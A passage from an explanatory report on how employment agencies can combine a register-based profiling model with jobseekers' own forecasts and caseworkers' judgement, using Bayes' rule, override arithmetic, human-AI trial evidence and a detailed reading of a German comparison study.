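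Recalibrating everyone's answers in the same way adds no information. It leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot improve ROC-AUC. It also works badly if some groups are more optimistic than others. A person who has just lost her job and reports a 60 per cent chance of finding work may well be right, while someone who gives the same answer after a year out of work is probably too hopeful. An agency that recalibrated their answers together would overestimate the second person's chance, and perhaps put him too far down the list for help. To avoid this, it would have to account for time out of work and any other characteristic that the bias depends on.

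### What can spoil the answers

Many people find questions about probabilities hard. In about one in eight answers in the New York survey (316 of 2,597), the stated chance of finding work within three months was higher than the chance within twelve, which is impossible. Mueller and colleagues left these answers out of their main results. Many respondents also said exactly 50 per cent, which can mean that they think the chance is even or that they have no idea.

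The wording of a question may affect how useful the answers are. The New Jersey survey also had a question on how many weeks people expected to remain out of work, which avoided the clusters at 0, 50 and 100 per cent. Mueller and colleagues converted the number of weeks into a monthly probability of finding a job. A 10-point difference in that probability went with a 4.0-point difference in job finding, compared with 2.6 points for the direct question about probability. With a sample of that size, the gap could be due to chance. Asking twice also helps. When Mueller and colleagues used the twelve-month answers to filter out some of the error in the three-month ones, the 5.9-point difference in the New York data rose to 7.1 points.

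Questions about facts can be confusing too. After a review in 2002, Australia cut its questionnaire from a maximum of 60 questions to 30, removed ambiguous wording and trained interviewers to read the questions out word for word. Before and after the change, researchers held in-depth interviews with samples of jobseekers to check what Centrelink, the benefits agency, had recorded. Duell and de Moraes report that the share with the right funding level rose from 82.6 per cent in 2002 to 90.3 per cent in 2004. The better questions may not explain all the improvement, and a person who hides something from Centrelink may also hide it from a researcher.

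Other people don't answer at all, and they probably differ from those who do. In the New Jersey survey, people who missed some of the next four weekly interviews had put their chances at 34 per cent on average, against 26 per cent for those who completed all four. An agency can make the questions compulsory, as Ireland did when it put them in the benefit claim, but this may produce careless answers instead of missing ones, and it ties the questionnaire to people's benefits. Denmark kept its tool voluntary and gave users full access to their results. Fewer than a third of jobseekers had completed it in 2015, and over half had by 2017.

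Accurate answers about health, addiction and criminal convictions are even harder to get, because a person may understand the question and have good reason not to answer it. Early Australian research, which Duell and de Moraes cite from Lipp (2005), found that jobseekers were less likely to reveal sensitive information in a Centrelink interview than in a telephone interview. They worried about their job prospects and about their eligibility for income support, which Centrelink also decided. This is the only measurement of under-disclosure that Duell and de Moraes report, and they do not say how large the difference was. The finding also casts doubt on 1998 advice from the tool's designers, who considered a face-to-face interview the most reliable way to collect accurate information.

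Privacy law lets Australians skip questions about medical conditions, but Services Australia's instructions to staff, *Job Seeker Snapshot*, require them to explain that fuller answers help the agency choose more suitable support. Declining to answer is also a separate category for disability and criminal convictions, so the model can in principle account for any tendency of people who decline to stay unemployed longer. If Anna has a health problem but says she has none, the tool will treat her as healthy and may underestimate her risk.

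Some people may choose the answers that get them what they want. In the Netherlands, the cutoff for an early interview was a 50 per cent predicted chance of finding work. Someone who wanted to see a caseworker could exaggerate her difficulties, and someone who didn't could claim to contact employers every day. These errors would go in opposite directions, so recalibrating the average would not remove them. The New York and New Jersey answers came from research surveys that were not used to decide what help anyone would get, so the accuracy of those forecasts may not carry over to a form that is.

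Australian providers can fill in the questionnaire on a jobseeker's behalf, and the government has paid them more for placing people with greater disadvantages. Like jobseekers, they could therefore gain from certain answers, and might profit from recording a lower level of education. The Department of Social Services' *DES Job Seeker Classification Instrument Guidelines* (2018), written for disability employment providers, state that since March 2020 providers have been unable to lower a recorded education or qualification level themselves. An update in September 2021 covered the evidence needed to support such a change.

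Requiring evidence works for diplomas, and some answers on the Australian form, including hours previously worked and country of birth, are pre-filled from the benefit claim. A specialist can check a reported bad back. But when Anna states her chance of finding work, no one can check it, and the outcome is known only long after the decision about early help.

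## Ways to combine a model's score with human judgement

Suppose the model gives Anna a 54 per cent chance of finding work within a year, but she is sure she won't find any. The agency can settle the disagreement with a formula or a fixed rule, or let a caseworker decide. The result depends mostly on whether Anna or the caseworker knows something that isn't in the model's data, and on how much weight that knowledge gets.

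### Letting a model do the weighing

The simplest method is to use jobseekers' answers alongside the agency's records as inputs to one model, as the Dutch and Australian tools do. The caseworker then sees one score. A flexible model can capture, for instance, that a jobseeker's optimism predicts less about their outcome after a year out of work. The agency can add caseworkers' impressions in the same way, as the Fribourg pilot did. But it needs many earlier jobseekers who answered the same questions and whose outcomes it knows, so every change to the questionnaire reduces the data it can train on. The model also needs a separate input for each kind of information, so it cannot use most one-off news about a jobseeker.

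Alternatively, the agency can leave its register model alone and fit a small second model with only two inputs, the first model's score and the human forecast. If this is a logistic regression, it has only three numbers to estimate, a constant and a weight for each input. It therefore needs far fewer people with a recorded human forecast, while the register model is still trained on everyone.

An invented example shows what such a model would do. Of 1,000 jobseekers, 500 find work within a year. At registration, 90 per cent of those 500 say they expect to, but so do 65 per cent of the other 500. Now take 100 people to whom the register model gives a 60 per cent chance, and assume the same percentages apply to them. Sixty will find work, of whom 54 are optimistic, and 40 won't, of whom 26 are optimistic. The combined model would therefore raise the estimate to 67.5 per cent for the 80 optimists,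 54 of whom find work, and lower it to 30 per cent for the 20 pessimists, 6 of whom do.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to write with odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of people who find work who give this answer) / (share of people who don't who give it)

The old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A pessimistic answer multiplies them by 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, and an optimistic one by 0.90/0.65, or about 1.38. Pessimism moves the forecast much further because it is rare among people who go on to find work. Most people say they will find a job, so the agency learns little when Anna says it too. If the agency predicts work for anyone with a chance above 50 per cent, a pessimistic answer reverses model forecasts between 50 and 78 per cent, while an optimistic answer reverses only those between 42 and 50 per cent.

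The calculation assumes that the model's errors and the jobseekers' errors are independent within each outcome group. Among people who find work, for example, those the model got wrong would be no more likely than the others to be pessimistic. In practice the errors are probably correlated, because Anna's answer and the model's score both reflect her earlier long spell of unemployment. A fitted second model allows for this by giving the jobseeker's answer less weight, but a caseworker who combines the two forecasts in her head has to adjust for it herself.

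### Rules that require agreement

If both forecasts are a plain yes or no, the agency can use a rule instead. In the same invented example, suppose the model predicts work for 70 per cent of the people who find it and, wrongly, for 40 per cent of those who don't. It is right about 350 people in one group and 300 in the other, so its accuracy is 65 per cent. The jobseekers are right about 450 and 175, or 62.5 per cent. With independent errors, the 1,000 people divide like this:

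| Model predicts | Jobseeker expects | Found work | Did not find work | Share who found work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 315 | 130 | 71% |
| Work | No work | 35 | 70 | 33% |
| No work | Work | 135 | 195 | 41% |
| No work | No work | 15 | 105 | 12.5% |

If the agency predicts work only when both forecasts are favourable, it is right about 315 people who found work and 370 who didn't, an accuracy of 68.5 per cent. If it predicts work when either forecast is favourable, it is right about 485 people who found work and 105 who didn't. That is 59 per cent, which is worse than using the model's or the jobseekers' forecasts alone. The only group in the table in which more than half found work is the one with two favourable forecasts, so predicting work for anyone else adds more errors than it removes. With other error rates, predicting work when either forecast is favourable could be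 the better rule.

The gain disappears if the errors overlap completely. If everyone the model expects to find work is also confident of finding it, requiring both forecasts is only as accurate as the model alone (65 per cent), and accepting either is only as accurate as the jobseekers alone (62.5 per cent). The errors could also combine more favourably than they would if they were independent. With the same error rates for the model and the jobseekers, requiring both could yield anything from 60 to 82.5 per cent. An agency therefore can't work out the value of a combination from two separate accuracy figures. It has to collect both forecasts for the same people, as Berg and colleagues did in Germany.

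The choice of rule also depends on how many people the agency can help, not only on accuracy. If the agency predicts work only when both forecasts do, it flags the 555 people with at least one bad forecast, of whom 370 stay unemployed. If it predicts work when either forecast does, it flags only the 120 people with two bad forecasts, of whom 105 stay unemployed. An agency with 120 places on an expensive course might well choose the second rule, even with its accuracy of 59 per cent.

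### What an override adds or costs

In many services, a caseworker sees the recommendation and can depart from it. The effect on accuracy follows from two numbers. Let r be the share of all recommendations that caseworkers override, and p the share of those in which the model was wrong. With only two categories, overriding a wrong prediction makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Accuracy therefore rises by r × p and falls by r × (1 − p), so that

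change in accuracy = r(2p − 1)

Suppose caseworkers override 13 per cent of the hypothetical model's predictions, and the model was wrong in 60 per cent of those cases. Among 1,000 jobseekers, they would correct 78 errors and introduce 52, raising accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. If they chose the same number of cases at random, the model would have been wrong in only 35 per cent of them, its overall error rate, and accuracy would fall by 3.9 points.

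Overrides improve accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that caseworkers override. Such cases get harder to find as models improve. At the same override rate, random overrides would lower accuracy by 7.8 percentage points for a model that classifies 80 per cent of people correctly.

The formula also accounts for the agreement rules. Suppose a caseworker starts from the model's predictions and overrides them whenever the model predicts work but the jobseeker doesn't. She makes 105 overrides, of which 70 are right, and gains 3.5 points. If she also overrides the model whenever it predicts continued unemployment but the jobseeker expects to find work, she makes another 330 overrides, of which only 135 are right, and these lose her 6 points. Acting on these jobseekers' answers therefore helps only when they are more pessimistic than the model, so an agency that records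 only its total override rate can't tell whether overriding helps.

The direction of an override matters even more when one type of error is worse than the other. If missing a high-risk jobseeker is five times as bad as intervening needlessly, moving people into the high-risk group is worthwhile whenever the model is wrong about more than one in six of them, while moving people out is worthwhile only if it is wrong about more than five in six.

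In practice p is hard to measure, because an override changes the help a person gets and so may change whether she finds work. This is the main difficulty in judging Swedish caseworkers' overrides.

### What people do with a score

In most research on people and models working together, a person sees the model's output and then decides, as in an override. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

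The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the system was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the system alone. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the system again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own opinion. Showing people an explanation or the system's confidence made no significant difference on average.

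Newer experiments have not changed these findings. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to that review, estimates from 1,955 measured effects that combining people with a system improves on people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those effects come with a test of the system alone, and for these the combination performs 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the system.

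These averages are a poor guide to any particular employment office, because results vary enormously between experiments, many of which used crowdworkers or students. The benchmark is also slightly biased against the combination, because it takes whichever scored higher in each experiment, the model or the humans, and so favours the one that got lucky. Still, combinations did worst on tasks that involve choosing from a fixed set of options, and profiling is such a task. An agency whose model clearly beats its caseworkers shouldn't assume that letting them override it will improve the forecasts.

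*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of 227 professional radiologists. They estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without predictions from an AI system that had only the image. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the correct answer was taken to be the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The system had a ROC-AUC of 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

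Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the system lacked. They also moved their estimates towards the system's predictions, but this did not make the estimates more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the system gave a disease a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. The radiologists failed to combine the two sources of information into a better forecast, although a simple second model, a logistic regression on the radiologist's unaided estimate and the system's prediction, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.88.

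Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the system's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which alone would only have reduced the gain. They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same image, and that can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

A caseworker could make the same mistake with Anna. Say that 15 per cent of all jobseekers stay unemployed for a year, and that the caseworker, having seen a long gap in Anna's work history, puts her risk at 50 per cent. The model, which has the same gap on record, gives 30 per cent. Since 30 is twice the average, the caseworker may take it as a further reason to worry, and if she treats it as independent evidence, Bayes' rule will take her to 71 per cent. But if her 50 per cent rests only on the gap, she should lower it, because the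 model has already taken the gap into account and arrived at less. (These numbers are invented.)

### Two trials in child protection

The best evidence that people can use a score well comes from American child protection, where officials also have more cases than they can look into and a model built on old records. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be taken into foster care within two years. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.76, about the same as that of the Flemish profiling model. The teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

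Children in the households with a visible score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. (An earlier version of the paper by Grimon and Mills gave 29 per cent.) An index of several kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant.

Teams with access to the score chose better among children with similar scores. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Among top-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams lacked the score and 0.1 when they had it, though this difference could be due to chance. The model used the family's past records but not the new allegation, which the workers could see. Their discussion notes suggest that the score reduced their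 need to search the family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases.

This division of knowledge resembles the one between a register model and a caseworker who has just talked to Anna, whereas in radiology the person and the machine worked from the same image. But a team of five who must agree may notice more than a single caseworker with a full waiting room.

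The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't. It could not include a group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead used assumptions that favoured the model to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Workers with the score still did slightly better at preventing harm than the model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the score helped workers, but weaker evidence that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have.

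Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score and kept their discretion. Here the score did lead to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So officials can improve their decisions by following a score more closely or by using it to direct their attention elsewhere. The direction in which their decisions change does not by itself show whether they used the score well.

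### Testing whether people know more than the model

An agency can find out without a trial whether its caseworkers have information the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's isn't enough, because a caseworker can forecast less accurately and still have such information. For example, a caseworker might misjudge how much age and trade matter but be good at spotting who has a job lined up.

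Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that takes account of this. Applied to jobseekers, it would work as follows:

1. The agency pairs up people whose records are as nearly identical as possible.
2. It compares the caseworkers' forecasts with what happened and adds up the errors.
3. It swaps the two forecasts in each pair, or leaves them, on the toss of a coin, and adds up the errors again.
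4. It repeats the swapping many times.

One way to test whether caseworkers know anything beyond the records is to pair jobseekers whose records are nearly identical and randomly swap the caseworkers' forecasts within pairs. If the caseworkers know nothing more, the swaps should make no difference to accuracy on average. If the real forecasts have smaller errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the caseworkers must be using information that isn't in the records. The paired records have to be close, or differences between them could be mistaken for expertise.

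Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information that the score lacked. The test can't show how a hospital should use that information, or whether the doctors would use it well if they could see the score.

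An agency running the test on jobseekers should ideally collect the forecasts before the caseworker sees the model's score. It should also keep the forecasts from affecting who gets help, because someone correctly predicted to stay unemployed without help may find work with it, which would make the prediction look wrong.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

If human judgement adds to the model's predictions only in some cases, the agency can use the model alone for the rest. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) gives a method for finding those cases. It divides people into groups within which no model of a chosen type can usefully rank them, then tests whether human forecasts correlate with outcomes in each group. Where they do, a simple regression on the human forecast refines the prediction; elsewhere, the regression gives the forecast no weight.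 In a task with chest X-rays, human judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients, although the doctors were no better than the models overall.

The 100 jobseekers with a 60 per cent forecast in the invented example could be such a group. The model can't distinguish between them, but their own answers divide them into people with a 67.5 per cent chance and people with a 30 per cent chance. Using those answers reduces the average squared error (the squared gap between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1) from 0.240 to about 0.218. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between the human forecast and the outcome within the group, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Here the covariance is 0.06, which guarantees a reduction of at least 0.014.

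A simpler approach is to send people with middling scores to a caseworker and use the model's score to decide the rest. This only works if the scores show when the model is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested systems that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When it separated them better, people given the system's advice more often outperformed both the system and their own first attempt.

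The radiology results also support dividing cases this way. Radiologists did better than the system when its prediction was uncertain. When it was confident that a disease was absent, it did better than radiologists, even those who could see its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate who should read each image for signs of one lung condition. They found that if a missed case is very harmful, a radiologist should take part in about half the readings, and in most of those should not see the system's prediction. Showing the prediction would be worthwhile far more often if radiologists combined it correctly with their own judgement.

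Few researchers have directly tried assigning some parts of a task to the person and others to the system in advance. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues did so, and their average gain of 0.22 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

An employment service should send caseworkers the cases near the threshold, because new information is most likely to change the decision there. If the threshold for the risk of long-term unemployment were 0.35, a caseworker would see someone with a score of 0.30 before someone with 0.60. Under the Dutch arrangement, people just below the threshold are seen later than those at higher risk. Seeing them early would take interviews away from the higher-risk jobseekers, so the agency would have to decide whether better sorting is worth having less time to help people.

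## A German comparison of model, jobseeker and caseworker

Berg and colleagues compared all three kinds of forecast for the same 1,158 Germans, who became unemployed between August 2012 and January 2013. For each of them they had the jobseeker's own estimate, the caseworker's forecast and the prediction of a model trained on the agency's records. (The figures here come from the version of September 2023.)

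### Three forecasts for each person

The jobseekers lived in five regions that together resembled the German labour market. Four to six weeks after they became unemployed, an independent company phoned them and asked for the percentage chance that they would get a job in the next six months. The interviewers promised confidentiality and explained that only researchers would use the answers, so the answers could not affect the help jobseekers received.

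The caseworkers' forecasts were already in the agency's files. At a first meeting, which lasted about 50 minutes on average, caseworkers placed each jobseeker in one of six categories. Two categories meant that the caseworker expected the jobseeker to find work within six months, and the other four meant the caseworker did not. Berg and colleagues could therefore use the forecasts only as yes-or-no predictions.

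Berg and colleagues trained the model, a random forest, on 29,130 people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier. Its inputs were age, sex, education, details of the last job, and up to seven years of records on employment, earnings, benefits and programmes. They counted any chance above 50 per cent, whether from the model or the jobseeker, as a prediction of work. The caseworkers never saw the model's scores, so the study can't show how they would use them.

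The outcome was whether the person started a job within six months of the interview. A job counted even if the person later lost it, but self-employment and work abroad did not. By this measure, 616 of the 1,158 people (53.2 per cent) found work.

The sample differed from jobseekers in general. Everyone in it was over 25, had not been unemployed in the three months before the current spell, and was receiving unemployment insurance, which requires at least 12 months of work in the previous 24. They had also agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their records. Only 46 per cent of the wider group entering unemployment in those regions that winter found work in the same period. The study is therefore less informative about people with patchy work histories, many of whom profiling is meant to identify, although the results were very similar when Berg and colleagues dropped the restrictions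 on age, benefits and recent unemployment.

### How often each forecast was right

In this study, the positive outcome is finding work, so a false positive is a jobseeker who was predicted to find work but did not. Some of the rates below are calculated from the published regressions.

| | Model | Jobseekers | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to find work | 67% | 80% | 53% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90% | 62% |
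| False positive rate | 53% | 68% | 43% |
| Accuracy | 64.7% | 63.0% | 59.7% |
| Of those predicted to stay unemployed, share who did | 67% | 74% | 57% |

(Berg and colleagues give the caseworkers' true positive rate as 60.3 per cent in one place and 61.7 in another. Only the second fits their accuracy.)

Predicting that everyone would find work would have been right 53.2 per cent of the time. The model, the jobseekers and the caseworkers were all only slightly more accurate than that.

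The caseworkers' average forecast was almost exactly right, but they were the least accurate about individuals. They predicted work for 231 people who didn't find it and continued unemployment for 236 who did. These errors almost cancelled out in the total, so an agency that checked only whether its caseworkers were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall would have missed them.

The model's 67 per cent is the share of people whose chance it put above one half, so it does not mean that the model was too optimistic. If everybody's true chance were 53 per cent, a perfect model would put all of them above one half. The jobseekers, however, were too optimistic, since the average chance they gave themselves was 81 per cent.

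Berg and colleagues report that none of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, including the model's lead of five percentage points over the caseworkers. That may be too cautious. The model and the caseworkers disagreed about roughly 460 people, and the model was right about some 260 of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But this rough calculation treats the trained model as fixed, while Berg and colleagues also accounted for how the model would vary with different training samples. The model was right about only 20 more people than the jobseekers were, which could easily be chance.

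### Why each source wins on something

The jobseekers have the highest true positive rate mainly because they expected work so often. Predicting work for everyone would have given a true positive rate of 100 per cent. The caseworkers predicted work least often, which helps explain why they have the lowest false positive rate. The model is between the two on both measures and has the highest accuracy.

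Berg and colleagues therefore recommend the jobseekers' forecasts to agencies that mainly want to avoid spending money on people who will soon find work anyway, and the caseworkers' forecasts to agencies that mainly want to avoid overlooking people who will stay unemployed. They recommend the model to agencies without a strong reason to prefer either.

This advice makes sense only if the thresholds have to stay at 50 per cent, but the agency can change them. Berg and colleagues also compared the sources at equal false positive rates. With a stricter threshold, the model has the same false positive rate as the caseworkers, 43 per cent, but a true positive rate of 72 per cent instead of 62. It would correctly predict work for about 443 people, compared with 380 for the caseworkers. So an agency that worries about overlooking people can use the model and raise its threshold to reduce that risk.

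The jobseekers' answers were also more accurate than the caseworkers' forecasts when a stricter threshold is used. In the published answers, 610 people put their chance of finding work at 95 per cent or more, and 397 of them found it. The caseworkers predicted work for 611 people, of whom 380 found it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the caseworkers. Around the start of unemployment, they made forecasts for the next six months, but the outcome covers the six months after an interview held about a month later. By then the jobseekers had some experience of searching. People who found work in the first few weeks had also left the sample, and the caseworkers may have been right about many of them. Some of the caseworkers' assessments were up to a year old, but this doesn't seem to explain their lower accuracy. When Berg and colleagues used only assessments from the last six weeks, the caseworkers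 did slightly worse.

### What the forecasts are worth together

The forecasts of the model, the jobseekers and the caseworkers agreed surprisingly little. The model's forecast matched the jobseeker's for 69 per cent of people, but about 60 per cent would have matched by chance, given how often each predicted work. The caseworker's forecast matched the model's in 60 per cent of cases and the jobseeker's equally often, compared with just over half expected by chance.

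Berg and colleagues measured what combining the three sources adds by using regressions to predict who found work from the yes-or-no forecasts. R-squared was 0.084 for the model's forecasts alone, 0.076 for the jobseekers' and 0.036 for the caseworkers'. Adding the jobseekers' forecasts to the model's raised R-squared to 0.130, while adding the caseworkers' instead raised it to 0.102. Using all three gave 0.140.

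The jobseekers knew things that seven years of records did not contain. Among people with the same model forecast, those who expected to find work were 27 percentage points more likely to find it. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The regression with all three forecasts starts from a chance of 11.9 per cent. It adds 23.7 points if the model predicts work, 25.1 if the jobseeker does and 10.1 if the caseworker does. That gives eight possible estimates:

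| Model predicts | Jobseeker expects | Caseworker predicts no work | Caseworker predicts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 61% | 71% |
| No work | Work | 37% | 47% |
| Work | No work | 36% | 46% |
| No work | No work | 12% | 22% |

If the agency predicts work for everyone whose estimate is above 50 per cent, the regression reduces to predicting work only when the model and the jobseeker both do, as in the top row. The caseworker's opinion never changes the result, because 10 points are not enough to move any row across that threshold. This remains true if the agency combines only the model and the caseworkers. The estimate is then 55 per cent when only the model predicts work and 41 per cent when only the caseworker does, so the combined forecast always matches the model's.

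The rule was right about 66.2 per cent of people, compared with 64.7 per cent for the model. In effect, it overrides the model whenever the model predicts work and the jobseeker doesn't, which happened with roughly 108 people. The override corrected the model in about 63 of these cases and introduced an error in about 45, a net gain of 18 correct predictions among 1,158 people. A gap that large would arise by chance around one time in ten even if each override were as likely to be wrong as right.

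Berg and colleagues also fitted the regression and measured the rule's accuracy on the same 1,158 people, which tends to overstate accuracy. They explain that the survey was too small to split into training and test sets. That is a good reason not to train a random forest on it, since their forests kept improving until they had about 15,000 people to learn from. But the regression has only four numbers to estimate, so they could have fitted it on half the sample and tested it on the other half. The 66.2 per cent result is promising, but nobody has checked it on new people.

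Whether the caseworker's forecast matters also depends on the threshold. If an agency offers early interviews to everyone with an estimated chance below 40 per cent, the caseworker's forecast decides the outcome whenever the model and the jobseeker disagree (the two middle rows of the table). For example, if the model's forecast for Anna is favourable, she is pessimistic and her caseworker is hopeful, her estimated chance is 46 per cent and she does not get an early interview. If her caseworker is also pessimistic, it is 36 per cent and she gets one. An agency that looked only at the headline rule might conclude that it could stop asking its caseworkers, even though their forecasts might decide these cases at its threshold.

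### Correcting the jobseekers' optimism

Nearly half of the jobseekers, 560 people, said they were 100 per cent certain to find work, and 66 per cent of them did. Of the 113 people who said 80 per cent, 52 per cent found work, and of the 126 who said 50 per cent, only 29 per cent did. The jobseekers' estimates were much too high but still ranked them usefully. The ROC-AUC of these estimates, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.67, not far below the model's 0.70, even though so many people gave the same answer of 100 per cent.

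Berg and colleagues corrected for jobseekers' optimism by moving the threshold to 0.87, chosen so that the share predicted to stay unemployed would match the share who did. Anyone who puts their chance of finding work at 85 per cent or less is then predicted to stay unemployed. This raises accuracy from 63.0 to 64.5 per cent, close to the 64.8 per cent reached with the best possible threshold, which is anywhere from 0.75 to 0.79.

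The match is not very close, however, as only 39 per cent of the jobseekers gave answers below 87 per cent, while 46.8 per cent stayed unemployed. Because people answer in round numbers, the next step up includes the 93 people who said exactly 90 per cent. That brings the share to 47 per cent, but accuracy falls to 62.7 per cent, slightly worse than with no correction, because 57 of those 93 people found work. Matching the totals does not ensure that the threshold falls at the point where people become more likely than not to stay unemployed, which in this sample is just under 80 per cent.

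An agency would do better to recalibrate its own jobseekers' answers than to borrow 0.87. Berg and colleagues say they don't know whether the value holds elsewhere, and optimism varies a lot. In the New York survey, people in their first three months of unemployment estimated their chances about right on average, while these newly unemployed Germans overestimated theirs by 28 points. In the survey behind *The Accuracy of Job Seekers' Wage Expectations* (2023), 89 per cent of unemployed workers thought it likely or very likely that they would find a job within six months, but 56 per cent did.

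### What the caseworkers knew

Reducing each forecast to a yes or no discards a lot of information, because a model score of 51 per cent then counts the same as one of 95 per cent. When Berg and colleagues used the model's actual scores, its R-squared rose from 0.084 to 0.134, a slightly larger gain than the jobseekers' yes-or-no forecasts had brought. An agency that already has a model only has to record the score alongside the category to get this gain.

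With the model's actual scores and the jobseekers' actual percentages, R-squared was 0.174, and adding the caseworker's yes-or-no forecast raised it only to 0.178. A favourable caseworker forecast was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance of finding work, down from 10.1 points in the yes-or-no regression, and the margin of error was almost as large as the effect. So part of what the caseworkers seemed to add was information that the model's score already contained but that was lost when the score was reduced to yes or no.

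The caseworkers' assessments were more useful as an input to the random forest. Berg and colleagues could train a second forest that included them because the agency had also recorded assessments of the previous year's entrants. Accuracy at the 50 per cent threshold barely changed, from 64.7 to 64.6 per cent, but the ranking of jobseekers improved. ROC-AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.711 in the survey sample and from 0.708 to 0.719 in the much larger administrative data. The R-squared of the forest's scores rose from 0.134 to 0.148.

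These gains are small but probably real, since they appear in both samples. They would help an agency that uses scores to decide whom to call first, but not one that uses only whether a score is above or below 50 per cent. Long work histories improved the forest less when it had the caseworker's assessment, which suggests that caseworkers were already taking those histories into account.

Berg and colleagues then asked whether a model could predict the caseworkers' forecasts. They reasoned that if it could do so perfectly, the caseworkers would add no information beyond the records and a machine could replace them. The model predicted the caseworkers' forecasts better than it predicted who would find work, but far from perfectly. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that caseworkers use information that is not in the records.

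Caseworkers may know things about jobseekers that the records leave out, but the difficulty of predicting their forecasts from the records can't show this. Two caseworkers may judge identical people differently because one is stricter, or the same caseworker may be more pessimistic on some days than on others. Such forecasts would also be hard to predict from the records, but the differences between them would contain no information about the jobseeker. The relevant test is whether the unpredictable part of the forecast correlates with the outcome, as in the test that swaps forecasts between people with matching records. The regressions come closer to testing that, and they suggest that the caseworkers knew a little more than the records and the jobseekers' answers together could show.

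In the September 2023 summary of their study, Berg and colleagues stated that jobseekers' and caseworkers' assessments both sometimes contain information that the model misses. In the November 2023 version, they added that this holds "to a lesser extent" for caseworkers. They kept this qualification in the 2024 version, and it fits the numbers better than the original wording.

### Differences between groups

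Jobseekers of all kinds were too optimistic, but the younger half of the sample, aged 43 or under, overestimated their chances more. In this group, 88 per cent expected to find work and 58 per cent did, compared with 71 and 48 per cent in the older half. Applying the same corrected threshold to everyone would therefore still overstate the younger group's chances.

All three sets of predictions were more accurate for older people than for younger ones, and for people with a mainly vocational education than for those with a more general or academic one. The caseworkers were the least accurate in every group, most clearly so among the academically educated. The model's advantage was greatest among men, older people and the vocationally educated. Among women, younger people and the academically educated, the jobseekers' own predictions were about as accurate as the model's, or more accurate.

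The evidence for relying on the model for men and on jobseekers' own forecasts for women is weak. Women made up 42 per cent of the sample, fewer than 500 people, and with groups of that size a gap of a few points in accuracy can easily be due to chance. The difference may arise because women tend to be less overconfident in forecasts of this kind, as other studies have found. If so, the agency could correct jobseekers' answers for optimism instead of using different sources for men and women.

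### Whether the result would hold in an employment office

Berg and colleagues recommend that agencies routinely ask new jobseekers for their own estimates and eventually add these estimates to the model. The agency would need several thousand answers with known outcomes, but collecting them wouldn't take long. In the five regions alone, more than 30,000 people became unemployed during the six months of the study and were still unemployed six weeks later.

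Getting honest answers is the harder problem. Berg and colleagues advise against having the caseworker or anyone else from the agency ask the question, because jobseekers might answer strategically. An outside company could ask it, but the agency can't promise jobseekers that their answers will only be used for research if it also uses them to decide who gets an early interview. The study shows what jobseekers know about their prospects, but an agency would still have to find out how much of that they would disclose.

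The help that people received may also have changed the results. *Mandatory integration agreements for unemployed job seekers* (van den Berg, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that three of the five researchers worked on. The trial tested the timing of integration agreements, in which German jobseekers and the agency set out what each will do. Among people with poor prospects, early agreements raised the share who found work within a year from 53 to 61 per cent.

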